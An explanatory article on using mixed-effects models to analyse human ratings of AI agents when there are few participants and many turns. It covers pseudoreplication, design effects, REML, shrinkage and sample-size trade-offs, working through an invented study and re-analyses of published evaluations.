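# Mixed-effects models for human evaluation of AI agents with few participants and many turns

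## Why can the turns of one participant not be counted as independent evidence?

A mixed-effects model is a regression model for grouped data, such as many ratings from each of a few people. Human evaluations of AI agents produce such data. Researchers recruit a handful of participants, have each of them work with several agents, and ask for a rating after every turn, which is one exchange between participant and agent. A long session yields dozens of ratings, so the study ends up with hundreds of ratings from perhaps eight people. Reporting the number of ratings as the sample size would overstate the amount of independent evidence.

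The ratings are nested, with turns grouped within sessions and sessions within participants. A session is one continuous stretch of turns by one participant with one agent. Two turns from the same session share a participant and an agent, and usually a task and a mood. Turns from different sessions of the same participant still share the participant. The agent conditions, meaning the agents or agent versions being compared, are crossed with participants because every participant uses all of them.

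Each participant rates both agents because people use rating scales differently, and one participant's 5 may be another's 3. If four people rated only agent A and four others rated only agent B, a couple of lenient people in the second group could make B look better than it is. When each person rates both agents, leniency raises both scores alike. Researchers usually also have half the participants start with each agent, so that practice and tiredness do not affect one agent's scores more than the other's. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) used the same design in *AgentGUI* to compare two interfaces for viewing recordings of AI agents at work. Eight participants answered questions about the recordings, once in a new interface and once in a standard one, and four of them saw the new interface first.

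### An invented study

Suppose that eight participants each rate 30 turns with agent A and 30 turns with agent B, on a scale from 1 to 7. That makes 480 ratings, 240 for each agent. On average B scores 0.40 points higher than A. The ratings vary for three reasons:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| How high or low a participant rates overall | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| How far a participant's own B-minus-A difference departs from the average | 0.5 | 0.25 |
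| Turn-to-turn variation left over (the residual) | 1.2 | 1.44 |

The 0.40 is a fixed effect, an average effect that the study aims to estimate. The first two rows of the table describe random effects, which are deviations specific to one participant, session or task. The analyst treats these deviations as draws from a distribution and estimates its variance. The textbook chapter *Linear mixed models* defines random effects as coefficients that vary between groups and fixed effects as coefficients that do not. A participant's overall leniency or strictness is a random intercept, and their departure from the average preference for B is a random slope. In the invented study the two are uncorrelated, so lenient people are no more likely than strict ones to favour B.

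The random slope allows the difference between agents to vary from person to person. If that difference averages 0.40 and is normally distributed across people with a standard deviation of 0.5, about one person in five would prefer A, contrary to the average.

### Counting the same person many times

Pseudoreplication is the error of counting repeated measurements as independent samples. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates it with a deliberately extreme example, in which a researcher draws two rats from a population whose true mean on some measure is 50 and measures each rat ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which excludes the true mean. Averaging each rat's measurements first and analysing the two averages gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4. The second interval is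 so wide that it is nearly useless, but two rats provide too little information about the population to justify a narrower one. Measuring the same two rats a thousand more times would estimate those rats' means more precisely but leave the population mean about as uncertain as before.

Researchers evaluating language systems have often made this error. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations of text-summarising systems from 2017 to 2019. Those that included a significance test mostly used t-tests or analysis of variance, which assume independent judgements, although in almost all of the studies the same annotator judged many summaries. To measure the effect of this mistake, Steen and Markert simulated ratings of equally good systems, using the differences between annotators found in their own study. With three annotators judging all 100 documents,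 the standard tests gave a significant difference in about 40% of the simulated studies, compared with the nominal rate of 5%.

Some recent papers still treat repeated judgements from the same participant as independent. In *MASCOT* (2026), which presents a system of several cooperating AI companions, participants judged up to ten pairs of conversations each and preferred the new system in 151 of 200 judgements. The reported p-value, about 3 × 10⁻¹³, comes from a binomial test, which assumes that all 200 judgements are independent. A preference this strong would probably remain significant in an analysis that accounts for the repeated judgements, but with a much larger p-value. In *Constraints are all you need* (2026), Vujkovic, Popovic and colleagues had 65 raters score the same 12 AI-generated web pages. They acknowledged the risk of pseudoreplication and repeated their comparison using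 each rater's average score for each way of generating pages. The method that led in the pooled analysis still led, although this study had 65 raters rather than eight.

### What 240 turns are worth

The more alike one participant's ratings are, the less each additional rating adds. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this similarity as the share of the total variance that two ratings from the same participant have in common. It ranges from 0, where it makes no difference which participant gave a rating, to 1, where all of a participant's ratings are identical.

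In the invented study, two turns by the same participant with the same agent share the participant's overall level, which has variance 0.64, and the participant's attitude to that agent. The analysis codes the agents as −1/2 and +1/2, so half of a participant's departure from the average difference between agents goes to each agent, in opposite directions. That departure has variance 0.25, and halving it quarters the variance, to 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. The shared variance is therefore about 0.70. Adding the residual variance of 1.44 gives a total of about 2.14, so the correlation between the two turns is 0.70 / 2.14, or about 0.33.

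From here it is a short step to the cost. The average of *m* independent ratings, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/*m*. If every pair of ratings correlates at ρ, each rating also overlaps with the *m* − 1 others, and the variance becomes

σ²/*m* × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

The factor in brackets is the design effect. For 30 turns and a correlation of 0.33, it is 1 + 29 × 0.33, or about 10.5. The 240 turns therefore provide about as much evidence about one agent's mean score as 240 / 10.5, or about 23, independent turns, such as single ratings from 23 different people. An analyst who treated all 240 turns as independent would report a standard error of 0.09 for that mean instead of about 0.31.

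A correlation of 0.33 would have a modest effect with two ratings, but with 30 turns it has a large one because it is multiplied by 29. The correlation also limits how much information one participant can provide. As the number of turns grows, they approach the equivalent of 1/ρ independent turns. Here that limit is about three, and 30 turns already come close to it.

### A reversed conclusion

Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues, in *Establishing best practices in large language model research* (Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association, 2024), showed how the design effect can change a published result. They re-analysed another team's study of whether a language model favours prestigious universities when it reviews medical abstracts. That team had paired each of 30 abstracts with 30 university affiliations, ten from each of three tiers of prestige, and asked GPT-3.5 to accept or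 reject each of the 900 combinations 250 times, which gave 225,000 decisions. The model accepted 38.4% of abstracts with a top-tier affiliation, 37.5% with a middle-tier one and 36.7% with a low-tier one. When the 225,000 decisions were treated as independent, even these small differences were highly significant.

The structure here is the same, with a prompt in place of a participant and a repetition in place of a turn, although no humans gave ratings. Gallo and colleagues compare the procedure to asking one person the same survey question 250 times, with no memory of earlier answers, and then analysing the replies as if they came from 250 people. They found an ICC of 0.69, which gives a design effect of 1 + 249 × 0.69, or about 173. The 250 repetitions of a prompt therefore carried as much information as 1.45 independent ones, and the original analysis had inflated its effective sample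 size more than a hundredfold.

Gallo and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects model with random effects for abstract and affiliation. In the simple analysis, the odds ratio of acceptance for top-tier affiliations relative to middle-tier ones was 1.04, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.06 and a p-value below 0.001. In the mixed model it was 1.07, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.22 and a p-value of 0.27. The estimate rose slightly, but the interval became much wider and now includes 1, so the difference is no longer statistically significant. The new interval does not rule out a bias. Gallo and colleagues put the power of such a study to detect a gap of five percentage points at only 33%, so the data support no conclusion stronger than "no evidence of bias".

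The original team had replied to earlier criticism by suggesting that a model's answers to a repeated prompt might count as independent because the model is complex and has built-in randomness. The measured ICC is evidence against this, as are later measurements. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports ICCs between 0.50 and 0.93 across 21 combinations of model and prompt, so ten repeated judgements of an item gave only as much information as one to two independent ones. For one model with highly correlated judgements, going from ten judgements to twenty raised the equivalent number of independent judgements from 1.116 to 1.123.

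### The difference between two agents

Dividing the number of turns by the design effect of 10.5 would understate the evidence about how the agents compare, which is usually the point of the study.

The 10.5 comes mostly from leniency. A participant who rates everything a point too high distorts the mean score of A by a point and the mean score of B by a point, and the difference between the two not at all. Medical researchers face the same arithmetic when whole hospitals try two treatments in turn. Arnup, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the cluster randomised crossover design*, explain the correct factor for such designs:

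1 + (*m* − 1)ρ − *m*η.

The symbol η is the correlation between two observations from the same group under different conditions. In the invented study, these are one turn with A and one turn with B by the same person. The person's leniency shifts both ratings in the same direction, but their preference moves them in opposite directions, so the shared variance is 0.64 − 0.0625, or about 0.58. Dividing this by the total variance of 2.14 gives an η of about 0.27. The factor is then 10.5 − 30 × 0.27, or about 2.4.

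So the variance of the estimated difference is 2.4 times what independent turns would give. Ignoring the grouping understates that variance, and applying the one-agent formula overstates it more than fourfold. In an example from Arnup and colleagues, a trial to detect a 10% reduction in the length of stay in intensive care would need 196 units if each unit received a single treatment, but only 27 if each received both treatments, one after the other. The second trial would run for twice as long.

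If all participants had exactly the same preference between the agents, ρ and η would be equal and the factor would shrink to 1 − ρ, which is less than 1. Turns from the same people would then be better evidence about the difference than turns from different people. The factor is 2.4 in the invented study because participants disagree about how much better B is, and some prefer A. More turns per person do not reduce that disagreement, so the number of participants limits the precision of the comparison.

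The same distinction shows up in the affiliation study. Every abstract carried all 30 affiliations, so an abstract's own quality drops out when one compares the tiers. A design effect of 173 would have made the interval for top-tier affiliations about thirteen times as wide. On the logarithmic scale on which such intervals are symmetric, it became six or seven times as wide. (The two models do not put their odds ratios on quite the same scale, so this is a rough comparison.)

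Cancelling out a participant's leniency does not necessarily make their turns independent. Lazic and co-workers had argued that when a mouse receives each of two treatments twice, its four measurements count as independent. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* replies that the measurements still come from the same mouse, and that counting them separately can raise the rate of false positives whenever the aim is to learn about more than that one animal. Zhao and colleagues took a cautious approach in their interface study, reducing more than two hundred timed answers to one average per person and interface. They then analysed the eight within-person differences, which removed differences in skill and reading speed between people.

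Raters can disagree enough to make a comparison inconclusive. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which three annotators rated how well eight language models summed up the emotion of 290 sentences in emojis. The annotators differed widely in leniency, with average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31 on a five-point scale. This did not harm the comparison, because each annotator rated every model on every sentence, for 6,960 judgements in all, but the annotators also preferred different models, which did. A conventional test that treated the sentences as the independent cases found significant differences in 19 of the 28 possible pairings of models. A test that treated the annotators as the independent cases found none, and all three annotators agreed on the better model in only five pairings. They disagreed partly because one annotator gave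 about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another gave no more for longer answers. Three annotators are too few to rank the eight models or to show that they are equally good, and leaving out a single annotator changed the winner in two cases out of three.

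## How does a mixed model separate differences between people from differences between agents?

In a mixed model each rating is a sum. One part belongs to the agent, two parts belong to the participant, and whatever remains belongs to the single turn. The equation for the rating that participant *i* gives to turn *t* with agent *j* is

yᵢⱼₜ = β₀ + β₁xⱼ + u₀ᵢ + u₁ᵢxⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

| Term | Meaning | In the invented study |
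|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Average rating over all participants and both agents | 4.6, say |
| β₁xⱼ | Agent effect: β₁ is the average B-minus-A difference, and xⱼ is −1/2 for A and +1/2 for B | β₁ = 0.40 |
| u₀ᵢ | Random intercept: how far participant *i* rates above or below the average overall | variance 0.64 |
| u₁ᵢxⱼ | Random slope: u₁ᵢ is how far this participant's B-minus-A difference departs from 0.40 | variance 0.25 |
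| εᵢⱼₜ | Residual: what is left over in this one turn | variance 1.44 |

A participant with a random intercept of +0.6 and a random slope of −0.7 rates generously, with an overall average of 4.6 + 0.6 = 5.2. Their B-minus-A difference is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, so they prefer A. Their expected ratings lie half of that difference on either side of their average, at 5.35 for A and 5.05 for B. Their actual ratings scatter around those two values with a standard deviation of 1.2.

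A mixed model infers the parts of a rating from the different patterns they produce in the data. A participant's leniency raises their mean ratings for both agents. The average agent effect shifts every participant's B-minus-A difference, whereas a personal preference shifts one participant's difference and persists across that participant's turns. Residual noise changes from turn to turn, so it mostly averages out.

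Separating a participant's preference for an agent from noise takes several turns with each agent. *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* (Barr, 2013) points out that with only one observation per person and condition, the variance of the random slope cannot be distinguished from random error. Even with 30 turns, if each participant has only one session with each agent, the model cannot distinguish a bad mood during the session with agent B from a dislike of B.

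The model treats the random effects and the residuals as draws from normal distributions with mean zero. There are then five numbers to estimate (two averages and three variances), no matter how many participants there are.

Published studies often fit a smaller model. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), 100 participants each rated about 17 short case descriptions on a scale from 1 to 3. The analysis included a random intercept for each participant and a variance component for vignettes, but no random slopes, because each person saw few vignettes per condition. This treats the difference between conditions as the same for all 100 participants. The paper calls the choice conservative, but if the difference does vary between people, leaving out random slopes usually makes intervals too narrow.

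### Writing the model in software

Most analysts type a formula and let the software build the equation. In lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the model above is

`rating ~ agent + (1 + agent || participant)`

The outcome is to the left of the tilde. Terms outside the brackets are fixed effects, and the software adds the average β₀ automatically. Inside the brackets, `1` is the intercept and `agent` is the slope, and the name after the bars is the group over which they vary. Here `agent` is the numerical code, −1/2 or +1/2. The double bar sets the correlation between intercept and slope to zero, whereas lme4 estimates that correlation if there is a single bar.

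Further groupings go into the formula too. Bates, Mächler and colleagues (2014), in *Fitting linear mixed-effects models using lme4*, write nested groups with a slash, so that sessions within participants become `(1 | participant/session)`, and give crossed groups a bracket each. Tasks are usually crossed with participants. Suppose that all eight participants bring the same 30 tasks to both agents. Each rating then belongs to one participant and one task, and the formula becomes

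`rating ~ agent + (1 + agent || participant) + (1 + agent || task)`

The random intercept for tasks accounts for some tasks going badly for everyone, whichever agent they use. Without it, that variation would end up in the residual. The random slope for tasks allows agent B to be much better at some tasks and no better at others. A study with few participants may not be able to support all of these terms.

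### Estimating the variances from balanced data

When every participant rates the same number of turns with each agent, simple arithmetic gives the variances. *Analysis of variance* (Gelman, 2005) explains that the variance among estimated effects equals the variance among the true effects plus the variance from estimation error. Subtracting the error variance from the variance among the estimated effects therefore gives an estimate of the variance among the true effects.

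The calculation starts with the residual variance, which measures how much the 30 ratings in each combination of participant and agent vary around that combination's mean. Pooled across all 16 combinations, it is 1.44.

Each of the eight participants also has a B-minus-A difference. It is the difference between two averages of 30 turns, so noise alone gives it a variance of 2 × 1.44 / 30 = 0.096. If the eight observed differences have a variance of 0.346, the part due to real differences in preference is 0.346 − 0.096 = 0.25.

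The same calculation applies to the eight overall averages. Each is an average over 60 turns, so noise adds 1.44 / 60 = 0.024 to their variance. Subtracting that from the observed variance of 0.664 leaves 0.64 as the variance of the random intercept.

Textbooks usually present the same calculation as an analysis of variance (ANOVA) table. A mean square is a sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information in that sum.

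| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 7 | residual variance + 60 × intercept variance | 39.84 |
| Participant by agent | 7 | residual variance + 15 × slope variance | 5.19 |
| Residual | 464 | residual variance | 1.44 |

Solving the three lines for the three variances gives the same answers, for example (5.19 − 1.44) / 15 = 0.25. The estimate of the residual variance has 464 degrees of freedom, while the estimate of the variance of people's preferences has only seven, one fewer than the number of participants.

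Subtraction can also give a negative estimate if the variance of the eight differences happens to be below 0.096, even though a variance cannot be negative. Mixed-model software instead sets the estimate to zero and reports a singular fit, meaning that a variance is exactly zero or a correlation is exactly plus or minus one.

### Maximum likelihood and REML

Real studies are rarely balanced, because people skip turns or stop early, and mean squares then no longer separate the sources of variation cleanly. Software therefore estimates the variances by maximum likelihood, which finds the values that make the observed data most probable. With few participants, maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the variances, and restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects for this.

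The eight differences are enough to show the flaw. Let *v* be their variance and *S* the sum of their squared deviations from their own average, here 7 × 0.346 = 2.42. Apart from constants, the logarithm of the likelihood is

−(8/2) log *v* − *S*/(2*v*),

which is largest at *v* = *S*/8 = 0.303. But the deviations in *S* are distances from the average of these same eight differences, and that average always lies closer to the data than the true one does. Dividing by 8 ignores this. REML adds a correction, which here is ½ log *v*, so that the function becomes

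−(7/2) log *v* − *S*/(2*v*),

with its maximum at *S*/7 = 0.346. This is the familiar rule of dividing by *n* − 1 when estimating a variance, extended to models with several variances and several fixed effects.

*Restricted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (Maestrini, Hui and Welsh, 2024) traces restricted maximum likelihood to work by Patterson and Thompson in the early 1970s. The method uses only combinations of the data that do not depend on the fixed effects. For instance, subtracting one participant's difference from another's removes the average difference, and eight participants supply seven independent comparisons. According to Maestrini and colleagues, variance estimates from ordinary maximum likelihood can be heavily biased towards zero when there are few groups relative to the number of fixed effects.

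In the invented study, maximum likelihood would estimate the slope variance as 0.303 − 0.096 = 0.21, compared with 0.25 from REML. With three participants whose differences varied just as much, it would give 0.13, about half the REML value. With 100 participants, the two methods would agree to within two per cent. Longer sessions do not remove the bias, because the divisor depends on the number of participants, not turns. Underestimating the slope variance also makes the standard error of the main result, the agent effect, too small.

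lme4 uses REML by default. It searches only over the sizes of the random effects relative to the residual, which in the invented study are two ratios of standard deviations, 0.8/1.2 and 0.5/1.2. For each candidate pair of ratios, the program solves a penalised least-squares problem, computes the REML criterion and moves to a better pair. The fixed effects no longer appear in that criterion, so, as Bates and colleagues explain, the program calculates them afterwards at the best variances. For the same reason, analysts switch back to maximum likelihood when they compare the likelihoods of two models with different fixed effects. On balanced data, REML gives exactly the same estimates as the mean-square method, as long as none of those estimates is negative.

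### Shrinkage

Analysts often want to know what one participant thinks of the agents. The mixed model's estimate of that participant's B-minus-A difference lies closer to the group average than the difference calculated from that participant's data alone.

Suppose that one participant rates B 1.40 points above A, a full point more than the average of 0.40. Part of that extra point is probably luck, since noise alone gives such a difference a variance of 0.096. The fraction to keep is the variance of true preferences divided by the variance of observed ones:

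0.25 / (0.25 + 0.096) = 0.72.

The model's estimate for this participant is therefore 0.40 + 0.72 × 1.00 = 1.12. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage. It grows when groups are small or the variance within them is large, as *metboost* (2017), a paper on regression for grouped data, describes. With five turns per agent, the same participant's estimate would fall to 0.70. The leniency estimates in the invented study hardly shrink, with a fraction of 0.96, because leniency varies a great deal between people and each person's average is based on 60 turns.

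Shrinkage improves the individual estimates on average, but it also pulls them closer together than the true preferences are. In the invented study, their standard deviation would be about 0.43, compared with 0.5 for the true preferences, so a plot of the estimates would understate how much people disagree. The fraction also depends on the slope variance, which is estimated from just eight people. If that estimate is zero, the fraction is zero too, and the software assigns all eight participants the same difference of 0.40, which a reader could easily mistake for proof that they agree.

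### One model, several sets of numbers

Two analysts can fit the same model to the same ratings and report different variance components. Instead of a random slope, many give each participant a separate deviation for every agent:

`rating ~ agent + (1 | participant) + (1 | participant:agent)`

For the invented study, this formula gives a participant variance of 0.5775 and a participant-by-agent variance of 0.125, while the slope version gives 0.64 and 0.25, and both analyses are correct.

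The two versions imply the same variances and correlations, and they give the same estimated agent effect and standard error. In the slope version, two turns by the same person have a covariance of 0.7025 with the same agent and 0.5775 with different agents, which gives the earlier correlations of 0.33 and 0.27. In the second version, the covariance for different agents is the participant variance, 0.5775. For the same agent, the variance of the agent deviations is added, giving 0.5775 + 0.125 = 0.7025. A person's B-minus-A difference contains two separate agent deviations, so its variance is 2 × 0.125 = 0.25, as before.

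*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) gives the conversion. With two agents, the participant variance in the second version equals the intercept variance minus half of the participant-by-agent variance, here 0.64 − 0.125/2 = 0.5775. The paper also shows that the equivalence fails when people differ little in leniency but strongly in preference, because the subtraction then gives a negative number. In the invented study, this would happen if the intercept variance were below 0.0625, and participants who gave A high ratings would then tend to give B low ones. Only the slope version can represent this pattern, and the participant variance in the second version would be estimated as zero.

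A third way of writing the model gives one variance per agent and a correlation between agents. It matches the second form under compound symmetry, which means that participants vary equally in how they rate each agent and that every pair of agents has the same correlation. *Equivalence of (0 + factor|group) and (1|group) + (1|group:factor) random effect specifications* (Jung, 2017), a question to a mailing list for users of mixed models, cites Douglas Bates, one of lme4's developers, for this condition. Since March 2026, lme4 users have been able to request compound symmetry directly with terms such as `cs(0 + agent | participant, hom = TRUE)`, where `agent` is now a label. For the invented study, this would give a variance of 0.7025 for each agent and a correlation of 0.82.

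The estimates also depend on how the agents are coded as numbers. By default, R codes a two-level label as 0 and 1, not −1/2 and +1/2, so the intercept describes how participants rate agent A, not how they rate overall. A single-bar model of the invented study would give an intercept variance of 0.70, a slope variance of 0.25 and a correlation of −0.30. That correlation comes from the coding alone and does not mean that strict people prefer B.

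If the analyst then adds the double bar, which forces the correlation to zero, the model now assumes that participants differ more in their ratings of B than in their ratings of A, only because A was coded 0. Bates and colleagues warn of this and advise using uncorrelated models only for predictors with a meaningful zero. With codes of −1/2 and +1/2, zero lies midway between the agents, and the model makes the milder assumption that participants differ as much in their ratings of A as in their ratings of B.

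### Eight assessors and three television sets

The public data set *TVbo* has nearly the same structure as a small agent evaluation, with assessors as the participants, television sets as the agents and pictures as the tasks. According to its documentation, the Danish manufacturer Bang & Olufsen had a trained panel of eight assessors judge three television sets showing four pictures. The assessors rated 15 characteristics and went through all twelve combinations of set and picture twice, according to the *Tutorial for the SensMixed application*, which makes 8 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 192 ratings of each characteristic.

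For the sharpness of the image, one suitable model is

`sharpness ~ set * picture + (1 | assessor) + (1 | assessor:set)`

The asterisk gives each combination of set and picture its own average. Fitting the model gives three variance components.

| Component | Variance | Standard deviation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 1.08 | 1.04 | 31% |
| Assessor by set | 0.49 | 0.70 | 14% |
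| Residual | 1.94 | 1.39 | 55% |

The assessor variance describes how much assessors differ in their overall rating level. A typical assessor rates everything about one point above or below the panel average. Because all eight assessors judged all three sets, these differences do not make the comparison between sets less precise.

The assessor-by-set variance measures how much assessors disagree about particular sets. An assessor's rating of a set typically differs by 0.7 points from the value predicted from that assessor's general level and the panel's view of the set. The gap between any two sets includes two such deviations, so it varies across assessors with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.49), or about 1 point. This variation corresponds to the random slope in the invented study.

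The residual variance covers everything else that changes when the same assessor rates the same set again, including inconsistency. Because the model above has no assessor-by-picture term, the residual could also have included personal reactions to particular pictures, but when the term was added, its variance was estimated at zero.

The third set averaged 10.2 for sharpness, compared with 8.0 and 7.5 for the other two. The standard error of a difference between two sets is 0.43. Its square is the sum of 2 × 0.49/8 = 0.12 from disagreement and 2 × 1.94/64 = 0.06 from residual noise. Disagreement has the smallest share of the total variance but contributes two thirds of the squared standard error, because it averages out over only eight assessors, while the residual noise averages out over 64 ratings per set.

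Comparing two pictures on the same set is more precise than comparing two sets showing the same picture, because each assessor's opinion of the set cancels out of the difference. The standard errors are 0.49 and 0.60 respectively, although both comparisons have 16 ratings on each side.

### Agreement with the paired t-test and repeated-measures ANOVA

A paired t-test is enough to compare two agents on balanced data. An analyst can average each participant's ratings of A and of B, then test the eight differences. In the invented study, the differences have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of √0.346 = 0.588. Dividing the standard deviation by √8 gives a standard error of 0.208, so *t* = 0.40/0.208 = 1.92 with seven degrees of freedom. The mixed model fitted to all 480 ratings gives the same estimate, standard error and *t*, and standard small-sample methods also give it seven degrees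 of freedom.

Repeated-measures ANOVA, the classical method for studies in which each person goes through several conditions, gives the same result. It divides the mean square for agents, 19.2, by the participant-by-agent mean square, 5.19, which gives an *F* of 3.70, the square of 1.92. The methods agree as long as the mixed model includes the random slope and none of its variances is estimated as zero.

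The textbook chapter *From the paired t-test to the linear mixed model* proves a related result for averaged data. With one mean per person and condition, a random intercept is enough, because subtracting one mean from the other cancels it. In the chapter's example, which uses reading times from 42 people, the paired t-test and the mixed model both give a *t* of 3.11 in absolute value, while an unpaired test gives 2.32. The course notes *Analysis of Paired Data* report that the paired t-test and the mixed model also match on a set of medical measurements, including in their degrees of freedom. The residual in such a model includes the slope variance, which is appropriate when comparing averages.

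With the older methods, the analyst must know which mean square to divide by. Gelman shows how this can go wrong, using a farming-style experiment in which each plot had two halves. Of his three attempts to analyse it with a standard program's ANOVA function, only the last made the correct comparisons. In a mixed model, the random effects in the formula determine the choice, so specifying them incorrectly also leads to wrong comparisons.

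For a simple balanced experiment, *Linear mixed models* calls repeated-measures ANOVA "perfectly fine", and a reader can check eight differences by eye. The mixed model becomes more useful when the data are messier.

Unequal numbers of turns are the most common case. Suppose one participant stops after five turns with each agent. A t-test on participant means gives that person's difference the same weight as everyone else's. The mixed model weights each difference by the inverse of its variance, so this person's weight is 1/(0.25 + 2 × 1.44/5) = 1.2, about two fifths of the 2.9 for someone with 30 turns per agent.

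Repeated-measures ANOVA normally drops a participant who has no ratings for even one required condition, whereas a mixed model keeps that participant's remaining ratings. This helps only if the observed data account for why the other ratings are missing. If people stop using agent B just before they would have given it its worst ratings, B will look too good in either analysis.

When participants share tasks, averaging over the tasks ignores that they are also a sample. Psychologists used to run one ANOVA by participant and another by item, and *Linear mixed models* notes that they often interpreted the two results without computing the statistic meant to combine them. A model with crossed random effects accounts for variation between participants and between tasks at once.

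### A small study of language models

In *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025) test the claim about missing data on language models rather than people. They wanted to know whether models detect sexism in tweets better in English than in Spanish, and trained and tested each model on three tasks with two ways of scoring. Three multilingual models worked in both languages, which gave 36 scores. The mixed model had a random intercept for each of these three language models and fixed effects for language, task, scoring and all their interactions.

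Models scored 0.032 higher in English (*p* = 0.011) on a measure of how much they achieved of the possible improvement over a simple baseline. Repeated-measures ANOVA also found the difference (*p* = 0.045). Benito-Santos and colleagues then deleted scores at random, 100 times at each level. The mixed model still found a significant difference in 95% of runs with 10% of the scores deleted and in 53% of runs with 20% deleted. The ANOVA gave no sensible estimates even with only 5% deleted.

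This is good evidence that mixed models can handle missing data. It is weaker evidence about small samples, because the deletions show how often a result persists, not whether it was correct. The two methods also made different assumptions before any data were deleted. The ANOVA compared the language difference with its variation among three models, which leaves two degrees of freedom. The mixed model had no random slope for language, so it compared the difference with the residual variation, which has 22 degrees of freedom.

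The three language differences lay closer together than expected from residual noise alone, so the data gave no sign that a slope was needed, but with only three models they could hardly have shown one. The result was also sensitive to the interactions. When Benito-Santos and colleagues dropped them, the estimate stayed the same, but its standard error nearly doubled and *p* rose to 0.16.

Their other comparison used six models that each worked in only one language, and again produced 36 scores. The language difference was therefore a difference between models, so the random intercepts contributed to its standard error, and the same software gave four degrees of freedom. The language difference was close to zero. In the invented study, leaving out the random slope would raise the degrees of freedom from 7 to 471 and cut the standard error of the agent effect from 0.21 to 0.11.

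## How far can many turns make up for few participants?

Longer sessions help only up to a point, because they bring in no new people.

### The variance of the estimated difference

In a balanced study, each participant contributes a single number to the comparison, their mean rating of B minus their mean rating of A. For participant *i*, the model gives this difference as

dᵢ = β₁ + u₁ᵢ + (mean noise with B − mean noise with A).

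The random intercept cancels out. Let τ² be the slope variance, σ² the residual variance and *m* the number of turns each participant has with each agent. A mean of *m* turns has a noise variance of σ²/*m*, so the two means together contribute 2σ²/*m*. The estimated agent effect is the average of these differences over *J* independent participants, so its variance is

(τ² + 2σ²/*m*) / *J*.

Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, uses the same formula to plan experiments on reaction times.

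Adding turns shrinks only the second term, so the variance cannot fall below τ²/*J* however long the sessions are. Adding participants shrinks both terms. In the invented study, with 30 turns per agent, one participant's difference has a variance of 0.25 from real preference and 0.096 from noise, so preference makes up 72% of the total. The two terms are equal at about 12 turns per agent (2 × 1.44 / 0.25), and beyond that, disagreement between people is the larger source of error.

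Longer sessions do not add degrees of freedom either. The standard error comes from the spread of the eight differences, and further turns make each of these more accurate but never supply a ninth. The degrees of freedom therefore stay at seven, one fewer than the number of participants. The 95% interval extends from the estimate by the standard error times a multiplier from the *t* distribution, and that multiplier is 2.13 with 16 participants, 2.36 with eight and 3.18 with four. (When the data are unbalanced, software has to approximate the degrees of freedom.)

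The table shows the formula's results for several versions of the invented study. The half-width is the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% interval.

| Participants | Turns per agent, each participant | Standard error | Multiplier | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 0.27 | 3.18 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 30 | 0.21 | 2.36 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.17 | 2.13 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 60 | 0.19 | 2.36 | 0.46 |
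| 8 | unlimited | 0.18 | 2.36 | 0.42 |

The first three designs all collect 240 turns per agent, yet the interval is two and a half times as wide with four participants as with 16. Doubling the length of every session in the original design only narrows the half-width from 0.49 to 0.46. Even with unlimited turns it stays at 0.42, so eight participants could go on rating forever and an estimated difference of 0.40 would still not be significant. Eleven participants with 30 turns per agent would just be enough. (These figures assume the true variances. A real study has to estimate them, and its interval will come out wider or narrower.)

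The same trade-off arises in medicine, in series of "n-of-1" trials, where each patient alternates between treatments. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) works through an example with an index of insulin sensitivity. The treatment effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 42, and repeated measurements on one person vary with a standard deviation of 23. An 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the specified size (80% power) requires either 96 people measured twice on each treatment or 80 people measured seven times on each. The second design uses 16 fewer people but takes 1,120 measurements instead of 384.

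Extra measurements help much more when the aim is to learn about one individual. In the invented study, the standard error of a single participant's own B-minus-A difference is 0.31 with 30 turns per agent and would be half that with 120. Yang, Steingrimsson and Schmid (2021), in *Sample size calculations for n-of-1 trials*, recommend first finding the designs with enough power for the average effect, then choosing among them by how precisely they estimate individual effects.

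### Sample sizes counted in turns

Evaluations of dialogue systems have often set their sample size as a number of turns. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup* (2023), Liu, Lange and colleagues calculated that comparing two chatbots takes 196 turns if users pick the better reply each time, and 667 if they may accept both replies or neither. The calculation treats every turn as independent, so seven people with 28 turns each would meet the 196-turn requirement. In their own pick-the-better-reply comparisons, however, the researchers spread about 200 turns over some 20 conversations and allowed each worker only one conversation.

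Newer work still treats a large number of observations as a source of power. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate the answers of ten language models to 62 questions, and they describe the power of their mixed model as "substantially higher" because it has 29,140 observations. But the number of observations reduces only the residual part of the variance. The comparison of any two models still rests on 47 people and 62 questions, and the published breakdown of variance has no component for differences in how people rate particular models. This barely affects the main result, in which two models deviated from expert answers by 47% to 49% and the other eight by 78% to 81%. It matters more for the claim that those eight are equivalent to within five percentage points. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that 47 participants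 may be too few to tell the eight apart.

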